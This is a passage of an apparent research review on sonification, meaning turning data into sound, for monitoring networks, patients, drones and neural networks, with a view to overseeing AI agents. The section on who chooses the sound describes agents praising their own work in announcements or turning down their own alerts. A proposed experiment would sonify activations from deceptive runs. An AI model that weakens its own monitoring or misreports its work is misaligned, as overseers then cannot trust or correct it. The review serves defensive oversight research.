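These were nearly ideal conditions. The recordings were short, with gaps of only about 20 seconds between attacks. Participants sat with their backs to the screen and had nothing else to do. No group did the same task with a dashboard, so the experiment can't show whether listening works better than watching one.

A rough calculation shows that precision depends heavily on how often attacks occur. A listener who clicks once for each of four attacks, with a precision of 0.85, also makes about 0.7 false clicks. Assuming the recording lasts three minutes, that is about 14 false clicks an hour, or 113 in an eight-hour shift. With one real attack per shift, fewer than 1% of the listener's clicks would be correct.

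The real figure could be worse. The paper gives a recall of 0.96 before training, but 110 of 120 is only 0.92. Counting several clicks during one attack as several successes could explain the higher recall, and would also raise precision. Over a full shift, the listener might click more selectively, but would then probably miss some attacks, even before fatigue set in.

### Searching for one packet

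An earlier experiment by Mancuso and colleagues did compare a visual display alone with the display plus sound. *Reflecting on the Use of Sonification for Network Monitoring*, a review by Axon, Creese and colleagues (2016), describes the experiment. Participants looked for cyber attacks on a military network. Each source and destination address had its own instrument and note, and the sound got louder when a packet exceeded a certain size. Adding the sound had no effect on performance, workload or stress.

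Axon and colleagues note in their review that the experiment tested only one way of turning the traffic into sound, so it doesn't show that other designs would fail. This mapping looks unhelpful because it gave every address a different sound but didn't mark the unusual ones, so a listener would have had to remember what each address sounded like.

The tasks also differed. Mancuso's participants searched recorded traffic for particular target packets, which Axon and colleagues compare to searching for a word in a text. A person who knows what the target looks like can find it by reading or filtering, and hearing the other packets adds little. In the Oxford experiment, an attack changed how the music sounded for several seconds. Sound is more promising for noticing that an agent has begun to behave differently than for finding out whether it ever emailed a certain customer, which an overseer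 would do better to check by searching the log.

In one other study, Gopinath played sounds for alerts from Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, and found that people recognised false alerts sooner. But Axon and colleagues pointed out in a 2016 review that the group without sound had to read log files and lacked the visual tools the other group could use. So the advantage may have come from the visual tools.

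### Water and a forest

Two field trials from a project called Datascapes tested sonification with experts during their normal work. Both turned the output of an automatic monitor into sound, as an auditory display driven by a probe would.

*Disclosing Cyber Attacks on Water Distribution Systems* (Lenzi, Terenghi and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that monitored the simulated water network of an imaginary town with five districts. An AI model had learned to reproduce the network's normal readings, so its error grew when something unusual happened. The designers used sound to convey the size of the error, whereas an ordinary alarm would give only a yes or no. They hoped operators would use their own experience to decide how serious the event was.

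The first design gave each type of equipment its own sound and played for about two minutes every hour. Expert reviewers found it too long and too crowded. The designers then cut it to five three-second sounds, one per district. If a district behaved abnormally, its sound either lasted longer or repeated more quickly. Each method had a musical and a non-musical version, making four designs.

Six experts in water systems and security used each design for one eight-hour day. The sounds played once an hour, so each person assessed 32 reports in all. They easily recognised when something was wrong but tended to overestimate its severity and underestimate the number of districts affected.

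The severity scores are hard to interpret because the experts had no fixed scale to learn. Lenzi, Terenghi and Moreno-Fernandez-de-Leceta (2020) wanted operators to develop their own sense of what counted as serious, so they worked out the levels only when analysing the answers (*A design-driven sonification process for supporting expert users in real-time anomaly detection*).

The researchers' accounts also differ on which design was best. The 2019 paper doesn't identify a best design and calls the numbers "not statistically relevant". *The design of Datascapes* (Lenzi, Terenghi and colleagues, 2024) reports that repeated, non-musical sounds gave the best results for detecting attacks. Repetition is worth testing again, but six listeners are too few to rely on the result. People also did no better with the sounds they liked.

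The experts ran into problems during the working day that a laboratory test would have missed. One expert was away from her desk for a few hours and missed some of the reports. Another had to turn the sound down because a phone call came through the same headphones. One participant had to stop all other work every hour to understand the sound, though she expected this to improve with practice. Most of the experts reported improving as the day went on.

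The second trial used continuous forest sounds to represent activity on the internet network of a Spanish technology company. An algorithm gave the network an anomaly score every minute, along with up to three reasons for it. Birds, insects and rustling represented the reasons, and became busier when a reason contributed to an anomaly. Rain became denser as the overall score rose. Thunder sounded when the algorithm classified the activity as an attack.

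The researchers had planned about two weeks of use, but because of the pandemic only two experts took part, at home, for three hours. They generally recognised attacks well. During demanding work such as debugging, however, they tended to stop noticing the forest sounds. "I even forgot I was listening to a soundscape," one said. They thought they might miss moderate anomalies at such times but would still notice the thunder.

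If that is right, busy people would rely mostly on the thunder, which is an alarm. The birds and rain could still be useful in quieter moments, or for deciding how urgently to respond after hearing the thunder. But this is what two people expected, and the trial was far too small to measure it.

One of the two also questioned the point of hearing the reasons, because they reflected how the algorithm worked more than how the network was organised. An overseer might also question the point of a sound that represented one layer of a model. Knowing which file an agent had just changed would probably be more useful.

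### Listening while doing something else

*A Sonification System for Monitoring Processes as Secondary Task* (Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma, 2014) describes a system for testing whether sound helps people monitor one thing while they concentrate on another, which none of the studies so far measured. The system simulates a process in real time and plays it as a soundscape while the listener works on a separate main task. It records how well the listener monitors the process. The soundscape should be easy to ignore during the main task but attract attention before a problem becomes critical.

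The same researchers published an experiment in 2016 that compared continuous sound, alarms and visual displays alone. The comparison with alarms is valuable because the ambulance trial with sonified ECGs had no group with an ordinary alarm. According to the paper's title, continuous sonification "enhances adequacy of interactions in peripheral process monitoring". But *Sonification in security operations centres* summarises the same experiment as showing no significant effect on performance in either task.

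If the summary is right, the sound didn't noticeably disturb people's main work, but it didn't help them monitor the process either. The researchers' own conclusion deserves more weight than another team's one-sentence summary, so the experiment probably supports continuous sound. Security staff worry that sound would harm their main task, but there is no sign of that in either account. Investigating a security incident may be harder to combine with listening, though, because it takes a lot of attention and often has to be done quickly.

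### A supercomputer as dance music

Many systems produce more data than anyone can follow by ear. In *Real-Time, EDM-Inspired Sonification of the Activity of a Supercomputer*, Alunno and Bientinesi (2026) turned the activity of a Swedish supercomputer, Kebnekaise, into continuous electronic dance music. Kebnekaise has 95 nodes, each in effect a separate computer, in ten groups. Every 15 seconds, each node reports how many processes it is running, how much memory it is using and how much data it is sending.

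Each group of nodes has its own part in the music, such as the kick drum, the bass or a female voice. More running processes add more notes to the pattern, higher memory use makes the pitch rise further during the pattern, and more outgoing data adds reverberation. Alunno and Bientinesi chose dance music because it is repetitive and people already listen to it for hours.

The nodes produce 95 × 3 = 285 numbers every 15 seconds, or 19 a second, which Alunno and Bientinesi consider too many for anyone to tell apart. (The residual stream of a small language model produces about 13 million a second.) They therefore combine the nodes in each group and bring one part to the foreground at a time, for about 30 seconds. After all ten parts, everything plays together for another 30 seconds. A full cycle takes five and a half minutes, so if a group starts to behave oddly just after its turn, it may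 not return to the foreground for five minutes. Listeners can avoid the wait by choosing which parts to hear, but then they need to know which ones to choose.

Two other choices make the music smoother and less informative. The program averages each new set of numbers with the previous one, which softens sudden changes. It also scales process counts and data traffic against their recent maximums, taken in the published examples from only the last eight sets, or two minutes. If activity doubled and stayed at that level, the music would soon sound much as it had before.

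This suits its purpose of giving staff and passers-by a general sense of how busy the machine is. Alunno and Bientinesi explicitly exclude detecting abnormal behaviour from their definition of monitoring, and they haven't tested what listeners can learn from the music. An overseer could borrow the idea of taking turns for a large group of agents, as long as serious warnings could interrupt at any time.

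### When a fault sounds normal

A display can also play everything and still fail to reveal a fault, as in Roddy's 2026 study of digital audio signals. The study used 300 two-second clips, some fault-free and others with one of three faults. The left channel carried the timing signals, and the right carried the audio data. A computer measured properties of each clip, such as how bright it was and how quickly its spectrum changed, and Roddy checked whether clips with the same fault grouped together.

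Stretching the signals barely helped. Combining the two channels helped modestly, and nearly all of that benefit came from one fault, jitter (irregular timing). On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more distinct groups, jitter scored 0.62 in the combined version. The other two faults and the fault-free clips each scored about −0.07, so clips with those two faults were hard to tell from fault-free ones. The timing channel alone separated jitter perfectly, so combining the channels was mainly an improvement over using the audio data alone.

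People might hear differences that these measurements missed, and Roddy recommends listening tests as the next step. For AI oversight, a designer could use the method as a first check, sonifying labelled runs and measuring whether the bad ones differ from the normal ones before asking anyone to spend hours listening. If the measurements for the two groups overlap almost completely, the designer should probably try a different signal before changing the instruments.

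### Why have operators been slow to adopt it?

In 2019, Lenzi and colleagues knew of no sonification tool on the market that could accompany the usual dashboards in a control room. A few organisations had built their own. In their 2016 review, Axon and colleagues mention one at Microsoft's cybercrime centre, for studying networks of hijacked computers, and another at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. Neither had been formally evaluated. Axon and colleagues found that few designers of such systems had tested them on users, and none had tested them on security analysts or inside a security operations centre.

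Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the main reason. In interviews for *Sonification in security operations centres*, 21 security staff listened to a prototype and rated five possible uses from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (very useful).

| Possible use | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitoring while away from the control room | 1 | 19 |
| Following information spread over several screens | 5 | 14 |
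| Detecting anomalies in traffic | 2 | 12 |
| Monitoring while doing other work | 5 | 12 |
| Resting tired eyes | 9 | 8 |

The most popular use for sound was monitoring while away from the screen. Some analysts work alone and still have to go to the shop or make a drink. One already switched on an alarm before taking a break, but had to log in after each beep to find out what it meant. A more informative sound could avoid some of those logins. Someone overseeing AI agents overnight might value it for the same reason, although a phone notification with a line of text could serve much the same purpose.

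Staff also foresaw practical problems. Eight of the 21 expected continuous sound to tire them. Loudspeakers would disturb colleagues who weren't monitoring, and headphones would make it harder to talk to the people wearing them. Some centres already had the radio on. An analyst at a company that monitors many clients' networks thought there would be "too many things going on". Staff would also need training, and a period of adjustment for each network before they knew what it normally sounded like.

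A water plant operator told Lenzi and colleagues that when false alarms reached as many as one a day, the only way to work efficiently was to leave the alarm system off. A listener who made 14 false reports an hour, as in the calculation above, would exhaust colleagues' patience much sooner. Lenzi's group hopes that continuous sound would avoid this problem by letting operators judge for themselves, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces false alarms in a real control room.

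Sound also fits poorly with how these teams work. One analyst explained that "everything we do is based around a procedure" and wondered how to get everyone to respond to a sound in the same way. An alert comes with a time, a rule and a record that a colleague can check. Without these, an analyst who thinks the network sounds odd may struggle to justify waking a manager at night. The interviewers therefore called for research into how to link an odd sound to the data behind it. An AI company would need the same link, so that an overseer who heard something strange could press a key and see the agent's last few actions.

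The missing evidence is probably the largest obstacle. Managers have little reason to pay for training and put up with the noise until someone shows that listeners catch attacks their present tools miss. Researchers can't easily test this without a working control room. Axon and colleagues planned to compare sonification with automatic detectors and with other ways of presenting the data. A company with many AI agents could make such a comparison using recorded runs, without touching its live systems.

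## Has anyone listened to the inside of a neural network?

In the 1940s and 1950s, operators often followed a running computer by ear. *Jingle Bits* (Fedorkow and Brock, 2018) traces the American practice to Jack Silver, a technician who had to watch the indicator lights of a new computer called BINAC for hours to make sure it was still working. He switched on a portable radio to relieve the boredom, and noticed that the computer interfered with it. From then on he could walk around the factory listening to songs, and only had to worry if the interference stopped. BINAC's engineers soon wired a loudspeaker to the machine.

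MIT's Whirlwind computer also had a loudspeaker, connected to one binary digit in the part that held the results of arithmetic. The speaker clicked whenever that digit changed, so different programs sounded different. At Whirlwind's speed of 50,000 additions a second, a loop of 100 additions would repeat 500 times a second, which is well within the range of hearing.

In Manchester, programmers could make a sound deliberately, using an instruction that sent a pulse to a loudspeaker Alan Turing called the "hooter". According to the British Library's *Restoring the first recording of computer music*, repeating the pulse on every fourth tick of the computer's clock produced a steady note two octaves above middle C. Programmers of CSIRAC, an early Australian computer, used its speaker to give warnings, to mark the end of a program and sometimes to debug, according to the University of Melbourne's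 *The loudspeaker*.

Operators learned how programs sounded when they ran correctly. Joe Thompson, who operated the Whirlwind computer from 1950, recalled that the same programs came in many times, and that an odd sound might mean a badly loaded tape or a failing vacuum tube. Some years later, an operator phoned the programmer Margaret Hamilton at four in the morning because her program no longer sounded like a seashore. She drove in and found the problem. In both cases the operator could hear that something had changed, but somebody still had to examine the machine or program to find out what.

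This was possible because the operators heard the same programs repeatedly and the computers were slow enough for their loops to fall within the range of hearing. Neither is true of a language model. A model also does nearly the same arithmetic for every token, whatever it is writing, so a loudspeaker wired to the chip would probably sound much the same whether the model was lying or telling the truth. The difference is in the values of the activations, so a designer has to sonify those.

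### A skin-cancer classifier

The closest published attempt used a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Winters, Kalra and Walker (2019), in *Hearing Artificial Intelligence*, sonified its penultimate layer. This layer has 1,024 nodes, and the final layer combines their activations into a verdict. A doctor photographs a suspicious lesion, and the system plays a sound made from those activations. After trying various methods, they settled on three designs:

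- **Every node as a note.** All 1,024 nodes contribute to the sound, so very little of the layer is left out.
- **One number.** A single score, running from good to bad, changes many properties of the sound at once.
- **Clusters.** Software sorts the activations into groups, and the sound conveys how close the new lesion is to each of fewer than 20 cluster centres.

Seven people new to the task judged lesions by ear with each design. Winters and colleagues measured their sensitivity and specificity, and whether they improved with practice. Listeners were most accurate on average with the single-number design, but a trained dermatologist preferred the clusters.

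Seven listeners are too few to establish how accurate each design is, and one dermatologist's preference isn't evidence of better diagnosis. Still, the result makes sense. When one number controls every property of the sound, all the cues agree, as in the sonified ECG. But 1,024 notes are far more than listeners can separate, and nobody has told them which ones matter.

The easiest sound to judge was also the least useful, because it carried only the classifier's score, which the doctor could read on the phone. A richer sound might let a doctor notice something the score leaves out, such as a lesion unlike any known group, but only if the doctor can understand it. Clustering is a compromise between richness and ease of understanding, which may be why the dermatologist liked it. But 20 centres are many more than the three or so voices that people can reliably count at once.

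An overseer would face the same choice between a tone that only repeats a probe's score and a sound made from a whole layer. The second could in principle reveal misconduct that no probe detects, but a listener would probably need long training to hear it and might never learn to.

Winters and colleagues also found that training software on the clustered sounds improved accuracy further. In that work, as in the group's clinical study, software came to do the listening instead of people.

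### Who was listening in the clinic?

*Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms* (Walker, Rehg and colleagues, 2019) reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 91% for a system that combines an image classifier with sonification. The study didn't measure how accurately anyone could diagnose skin cancer by ear.

The system used the clustered design. The researchers ran a clustering program 100 times from random starting points and kept the solution with the smallest error. Each cluster centre got its own pitch, and "alert" sounds for malignancy changed the loudness, timbre and duration. The designers originally expected doctors to listen, but made listening optional because clinics proved too noisy. They analysed the sounds in other ways, including with spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time.

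The laboratory test used 482 images, half of them malignant. Other software classified the resulting sounds, using 80% of them for training and the rest for testing. It achieved an AUROC of 0.931 from the raw audio and 0.988 from the spectrograms, compared with 0.976 for the original image classifier. The difference between 0.988 and 0.976 is too small to show a real improvement. The images came from the database used for the original classifier, which probably made the task easier.

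The clinical test covered 63 lesions that a dermatologist in Tel Aviv had found suspicious enough to remove. Biopsies classified 28 as cancerous or potentially cancerous, and 35 as benign.

| What was judged | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Image classifier | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 91% |
| Raw sound | Second classifier | AUROC 0.819 |
| Area of the spectrogram | Measurement by software | AUROC 0.808 |
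| Shapes in the spectrogram | Person looking at it | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 69% |
| Sound | Person listening | Not measured |

The headline combines the classifier's specificity with the sensitivity of the person looking at spectrograms. No single method achieved both, and simple combinations wouldn't either. If the doctor treats a lesion as malignant when either method flags it, specificity can't be higher than 69%. If both methods have to flag it, sensitivity can't be higher than 50%. Walker and colleagues also report that 88.9% of positive results and 88.9% of negative results were correct, but these figures mix the two methods in the same way.

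The person looking at the spectrograms classified a lesion as malignant if its sound contained frequencies above 3,000 Hz or had at least four saw-tooth spikes. Judging by the description of the method, the researchers appear to have chosen these rules after measuring the same 63 lesions, which would make the result look better than it would be on new patients. The designers had also given a saw-tooth sound to images that the classifier classified as malignant, so the spikes partly reflected the classifier's output and weren't independent evidence.

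Even so, the spectrograms identified 24 malignant lesions, while the classifier identified 14. The 24 included all 11 carcinomas, of which the classifier found seven. But the spectrograms also produced 11 false alarms, compared with the classifier's three. Lowering the classifier's threshold might have had a similar effect, but the researchers don't report its results at other thresholds in the clinic.

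The sound itself probably added no information, because a fixed rule produced it from the 1,024 activations. A second classifier can use the activations better than the first one did, but engineers could train it on them directly. The study didn't test whether a person could hear something in the sound that software misses.

Bostel Technologies funded the work and had ties to several of the researchers, one of whom was an inventor on a patent for the system. In 2021 the same group published *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis*, which again sonified the 1,024 nodes to compare images from a dermatologist's instrument with ordinary smartphone photographs.

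### Turning faces into voices

*Deep Sensory Substitution* (Port, Kim and Patel, 2020) did play a network's internal numbers to people and measure what they heard. It used FaceNet, a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers. FaceNet is trained to produce lists that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for different people, so the distance between two lists shows how alike the faces are.

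Their system, Earballs, turns each list into about a second of speech-like noise. Nobody has to decide which number controls pitch or loudness. Instead, a second network learns to generate sounds that resemble recorded speech while keeping the distances between faces. For each pair of faces, it tries to reduce the error

| dₓ / mean(dₓ) − dᵧ / mean(dᵧ) |

Here dₓ is the distance between the two lists of numbers, dᵧ is the distance between the two sounds, and each mean covers all the pairs in a batch. If two faces are twice as far apart as the average pair of faces, their sounds should be twice as far apart as the average pair of sounds. In the version closest to human hearing, the distance between sounds depends on a frequency scale that matches how people perceive pitch.

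In a listening test, 21 people each heard three reference sounds, made from photographs of three different people, and matched eight more sounds to them. The 15 who heard Earballs got 67% right, and the six who heard a baseline without the distance rule got 57%. Guessing would give 33%. Listeners could therefore hear some of the information, but by a standard calculation the difference between Earballs and the baseline could be chance. The baseline probably did well because similar numbers tend to produce similar sounds even without the rule.

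The test was easier than it looks because the researchers used only sets of three people whom FaceNet's numbers clearly separated, discarding about 68% of the candidate sets. But the listeners got no training and no explanation of what "similar" meant, which made the test harder.

The sounds contained much more information than people could hear. When a computer compared the sounds by distance, it matched 99% of them to the same person as FaceNet's own numbers did. The computer's task was different and used many more faces, but the result shows the risk of checking a sonification only by computer. A sonification could preserve nearly everything in a model's activations while listeners still get only two out of three answers right.

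Keeping the distances also made the sounds worse. As Port and colleagues gave the rule more weight, the output went from one clean voice to a noisy chorus and then to plain noise, in which listeners could hardly tell one sound from another. The researchers chose a setting in between.

This method could help an overseer by making unfamiliar activity sound unfamiliar. Unlike a single measure of distance from ordinary runs, a map that keeps all the distances might give fraud and a harmless change of language different sounds. But ordinary language models don't learn to arrange their activations by how honest or dangerous the behaviour is. Two runs could be close together because both are about tax law, even if only one involves cheating. A developer would first need to train a network to group similar kinds of conduct, which requires labelled examples.

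Port and colleagues also mention an earlier system that encoded hand postures as sound. Its inventor learned to recognise 15 postures better than chance, but he was the only listener, and he had designed the sounds.

### Networks that work with sound

Sound has an advantage when the network processes audio, because an explanation can be part of the recording. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) introduced AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits from zero to nine. The researchers trained networks to recognise the digit or the speaker's gender, then worked backwards from each answer, layer by layer, to score how much every part of the recording had contributed to it.

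The researchers tested whether the scores reflected what the networks relied on. The scores suggested that one network judged gender mainly from the lowest frequencies of the voice. When the researchers shifted the frequencies of men's voices up and women's down, the network's accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%, so it usually gave the opposite answer. In another test, they silenced 1% of the samples in recordings of spoken digits. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92% when they chose the samples at random, but to 77% when they chose the highest-scoring ones.

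A picture of these scores is hard to read. Becker and colleagues couldn't easily connect the highlighted regions with speech sounds. *AudioMNIST*, an expanded version of the paper published in 2023, introduced "audible heatmaps", which present the explanation as sound. In a user study, people found these easier to interpret than the visual version.

This is evidence that people can understand a network's decision better by ear. But the explanation was audio, like the input, so listeners didn't have to learn which pitch stood for which quantity. They already knew what "seven" sounds like when they heard which part of the spoken word mattered. A language model's input is mostly text, so the equivalent explanation would highlight the words that mattered, and a person would read it rather than listen to it.

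The explanations are also about the input rather than the network's internal concepts. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that most explanation methods for audio share this limit. These methods can identify an important moment in a recording, but they don't directly explain what hidden neurons encode.

*Visualizing and sonifying how an artificial ear hears music* (2020) presents Immersions, software that works more directly with the neurons of a network trained on music. The user chooses a region of the network, and the program searches for sounds that activate it strongly. The user can then hear roughly what that region responds to, while a moving diagram shows the activity of the neurons. This method depends on the network accepting sound as input. With a language model, the same kind of search would produce text.

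### Hearing a network learn

Some engineers have listened to training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. A layer's *gradient norm* is the size of the adjustment proposed for that layer. If the norms grow out of control, training fails.

Perone, in *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*, sonified a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits. Each of its four layers gets a tone of

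f = 200 + 100 × gradient norm (Hz)

so a norm of 1 gives 300 Hz and a norm of 5 gives 700 Hz. Each tone lasts 10 milliseconds, and a 20-millisecond silence marks the end of each training step. At that rate, 200 steps take about 12 seconds.

In Perone's recordings, the pitch rises as the gradients grow. When the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) is far too high, the pitch shoots up, then the calculation breaks down and produces a distinctive final sound. As with Hamilton's seashore, a familiar process suddenly sounds wrong. But a few lines of code could detect the same breakdown and stop the run, and Perone didn't test whether listeners notice problems that such code would miss.

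One reader, a blind engineer, did have a practical use for it. They commented that they already followed training by having a screen reader speak the numbers, and that tones might give a better feel for what was happening. They could then return to the spoken numbers to check an impression. For this engineer, who could not use a visual dashboard, the alternative to tones was speech. They also wanted a smoother sound.

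Lyu, Li and Wang's *AIive* puts a small neural network into virtual reality. The neurons appear as glowing, floating spheres, and the pitch of a tone follows the network's accuracy or its loss, a measure of error. When both tones are on, accuracy plays in the right ear and loss in the left. Users can grab a neuron, which changes its weights, and move it around until the accuracy tone sounds high. Lyu and colleagues call the system artistic and leave a study of its educational value for later.

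These displays mainly convey numbers that engineers already plot. They might help someone monitor a long training run by ear, though nobody has measured how well. They don't show what a finished model is doing.

### Language models as music

Several people have turned language models into music. *LLM Forest Orchestra*, inspired by the fungal networks that connect trees in a forest, converts a model's activations and attention patterns (which measure how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) into layers of notes. Users can pick the scale and the instruments. They can also run the program without a model by using "mock latents", which are made-up numbers. This is useful for musical demonstrations, but it also shows that pleasant, structured music doesn't require a model. Anyone proposing such a display for oversight would therefore need to test whether listeners can distinguish real data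 from shuffled data.

Vigier's *LLM Sonification* goes much further. Part of the project turns the weights of Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model, into music, including a four-act opera and a house track. The weights don't change while the model is running, so this music is the same whatever the model is doing. At most, it could help someone compare two versions of a model.

The part closest to what an overseer would want uses activations from real prompts. Vigier takes ten pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and finds the direction in the activations that best separates them, called the *refusal direction*. The program scores new activations along this direction, much as a probe does, but doesn't convert the result to a probability. A higher score brings in an organ and makes the music more dissonant. The program can play a safe and an unsafe prompt side by side, and it can turn 100 harmful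 requests from a public test set into an album. It can also compare a model with a version with the refusal direction removed, so that people can listen for the layers that changed.

It has some obvious weaknesses as a monitor. The direction comes from only ten pairs of prompts, so it may partly reflect their topics or wording. It responds to harmful requests, but an agent may misbehave after an innocent one. The score is only one of several influences on the notes, which pass through a small untrained network. A later version replaces that network with one trained on house music. A listener can't easily tell whether a striking phrase came from the language model or from the program that composes the music.

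In *Listening to Black Boxes*, a student project, Barry Yu (2026) plans to use parameter mapping on the internal values of neural networks, including language models, whose repeated structure maps naturally onto time. Yu also wonders whether a well-trained model might sound more beautiful than a poor one, which would make it easier for overseers to listen to for long periods. The published description contains no results, and there is no obvious reason why a capable model that deceives people would sound uglier than an honest one.

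### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether people can hear anything useful in a language model's activations. Vigier and *LLM Forest Orchestra* present music but no listening test. Existing tests used a skin-cancer classifier, a face network and an audio classifier, and in each case the listener judged a short, finished sound. Nobody has asked people to listen to a neural network for an hour and notice when its behaviour changes.

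A first experiment could be small. Researchers could record activations from pairs of runs, one honest and one deceptive, with both runs on the same task so that listeners don't simply learn to recognise the topic. They could then turn each recording into sound in two ways, one playing only a probe's score and the other conveying more of the activations. After practising on labelled examples, listeners would judge new pairs, including some with a kind of deception that was absent from both their practice and the probe's training data. If they judged those unfamiliar cases better with the richer sound than with the probe score, it would be the first direct evidence that listening to a model's activations can reveal something its probe misses.

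## Can sound help one person supervise several AI agents?

Software developers often run several coding agents at once, each working on a different part of a program, and struggle to keep track of them. In *Agent FM for Claude Code & Codex*, Deshpande describes usually running 6 to 10 agents and losing track of which one is stuck, which is waiting for approval, and which "has quietly gone off the rails". A user commenting on *PeonPing*, hunted.space's page about a sound tool, describes starting a task, switching windows, and realising 15 minutes later that the agent had been waiting for approval the whole time.

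Software can easily detect that an agent is waiting, because the agent stops and asks, but it gets no such signal when an agent starts doing the wrong thing.

### How the sound tools work

In 2026, developers could choose from several small programs that make coding agents audible. Many of these programs use *hooks*, which run a user's own script at particular moments in an agent's work. Anthropic documents the process for its coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent decides to run a command:

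1. Claude Code fires an event called PreToolUse before the command runs.
2. It checks the user's settings for scripts that match the event. A script can apply to every tool or only to one, such as Bash, which runs commands.
3. It starts the script and passes it a description of the event, including the full command.
4. The script chooses a sound and sends it to the computer's audio player.

Other events mark a failed command, a request for permission, and the end of the agent's turn. The description also includes a session number and the agent's working folder, so a script can give each agent its own sound.

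The simplest tools play a sound when an agent finishes or needs something. One of them, PeonPing's *peon-ping*, uses lines from video-game characters. By default, an orc from Warcraft asks "Something need doing?" when an agent needs permission and says "Work, work" when the agent finishes. Users can assign different characters to different folders to help tell projects apart. They can also silence the finishing line for short tasks and for sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts.

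Other tools give each kind of action its own sound. claude-sfx's *Hear your agent think* lists seven sounds, including a soft rising tone for reading, a sonar ping for searching, and a burst of noise for running a command. To limit the noise, the program merges repeats of a sound within 200 milliseconds and plays at most eight sounds in ten seconds. polyterative's *Sonifying AI Work* describes thear, a tool that sends events to the music program Ableton Live. Tool calls trigger short percussive hits, and the size of each saved file changes the tone of the music. Agent Vibes, announced in *Your agent is vibing. Now you can hear it*, turns an agent's reads, runs and failures into continuous generated music.

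These tools convey much more than a chime when an agent finishes, but the extra information may not help. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper about supervising coding agents, argues that oversight depends less on showing more information than on providing relevant information at the right time. A ping for every search rarely gives the supervisor relevant information.

*Codevator* (educlopez, 2026) works the other way round, playing elevator music while the agent works and stopping when the agent needs permission or becomes idle. It therefore signals the important event with silence, which is easier to miss than a new sound. A developer with one agent would probably notice when the music stopped. But if six agents each had their own music, the developer could easily miss one stopping while the other five kept playing.

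Some tools use speech. Agent FM gives each agent a "station" and offers a mix of them all. A language model from Google or OpenAI condenses the agents' activity into spoken updates about progress, errors and decisions. Radio Agent's *Building a Radio Station for AI Agents* describes a system that plays background music with quiet tones for routine events. When an agent finishes, fails or gets stuck, the music fades and a voice explains what happened. Speech can name the agent and the task, which a chime can't do unless the listener has learned a code. But speech is slow. Radio Agent's announcements last about five seconds each, so 12 a minute would leave no gaps.

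None of these makers reports testing their tool on users. They offer demonstrations and their own experience, and PeonPing also has enthusiastic comments. Radio Agent's guide says the tones become subconscious after about half an hour, and that listeners then "just know whether the session is healthy". This is testable, but the research on inattentional deafness gives reason to doubt it, because a listener who has stopped noticing the tones may also miss an unusual one.

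### Who chooses the sound?

Letting an agent announce its own progress is harmless for a developer who wants to know when to return to it, but it's a serious weakness for oversight.

Radio Agent has an optional feature in which agents rewrite their own announcements in the style of a relaxed radio host. "Completed: auth refactor" becomes "Auth refactor landed. Single commit, tests pass. Solid work," so the listener also hears the agent's opinion of its own work. PeonPing has a mode in which the agent picks its own sounds. Users can also ask the agent to change the tool's settings, including the volume, so an agent with that access could turn down its own alerts.

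Agent FM is somewhat better in this respect because the narrator is a separate model. But Deshpande promises updates only when an agent makes a "visible" assumption or decision, and the narrator could miss misconduct that looks like ordinary work.

A company that wants to use sound for oversight should generate it directly from the log and prevent the agent from changing the display. Claude Code partly supports this. According to Anthropic, administrators can install hooks that a user's ordinary settings can't turn off.

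### Supervising four drones

The best evidence on using sound to supervise several machines comes from research on drones. In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Donmez, Cummings and Graham (2009) asked 39 US military personnel, none of them drone operators, to supervise simulated drones on a strike mission, once with one drone and once with four. Wind sometimes blew a drone off course or made it late for a target, and the participants had to correct both problems. They also had to click a button whenever they heard "Push" in radio chatter, about every 27 seconds.

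Each problem had either a single beep or a continuous sound, which gave four groups of participants.

| Problem | Beep | Continuous sound |
|---|---|---|
| Drone off course | 1,000 Hz for about 8 milliseconds | Like wind in a convertible, growing louder and changing as the drone drifted |
| Drone late for target | 415 Hz for about 18 milliseconds | Like an organ chord, changing when a drone was going to be late |

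People who heard the wind sound corrected a drifting drone 1.9 seconds (19%) sooner on average, which implies that reaction times fell from about 10 seconds to about 8. They were faster whether they supervised one drone or four. The organ chord did not speed up corrections.

Donmez and colleagues suggest that the wind sound helped because drifting is gradual. The sound began to change before a drone had completely left its course, so listeners could anticipate the problem. The chord gave no advance warning because a drone was either late or not. If this explanation is right, a continuous sound would suit a probe score that climbs during a run, but an ordinary chime would probably work just as well for a request for approval.

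With four drones, people who heard the wind sound took longer to deal with late arrivals than people who heard the off-course beep. People who heard both the wind sound and the late-arrival beep were slowest, possibly because the wind drowned out the beep. Participants still dealt with every late arrival in time. An overseer listening to continuous music from several agents could have similar trouble hearing a short chime.

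The comparison probably overstates the wind sound's advantage, because the beeps were extremely short and played only once. Researchers had modelled them on a real army control station, but 66% of the people given a beep complained that it was hard to distinguish from background noise. A longer, repeating alarm might have worked as well as the wind sound.

The experiment also gave participants eight problems in each session, whether these all happened to one drone or were spread over four. But someone supervising six AI agents would probably face far more requests and errors than someone supervising one.

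The sounds didn't identify the drone either. The wind sound followed whichever drone was furthest off course, so people had to look at the screen to find it. Donmez and colleagues doubted that operators could distinguish separate sounds for each drone. They cited earlier research in which one general alarm worked better than several individual ones, particularly with a visual cue. The equivalent for coding agents would be a chime and a highlighted window.

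### One tone for each of six patients

Separate sounds may be easier to follow if they play one after another. *Evaluating head-worn displays for alarm prioritisation and situation awareness in multiple-patient contexts* (Pascale, 2018) tested a display that played one tone for each of six simulated patients, always in the same order. A low tone meant the patient's vital signs were normal. A higher, wavering tone meant at least one vital sign was too high or too low, and a still higher tone with a faster waver meant at least one was critical.

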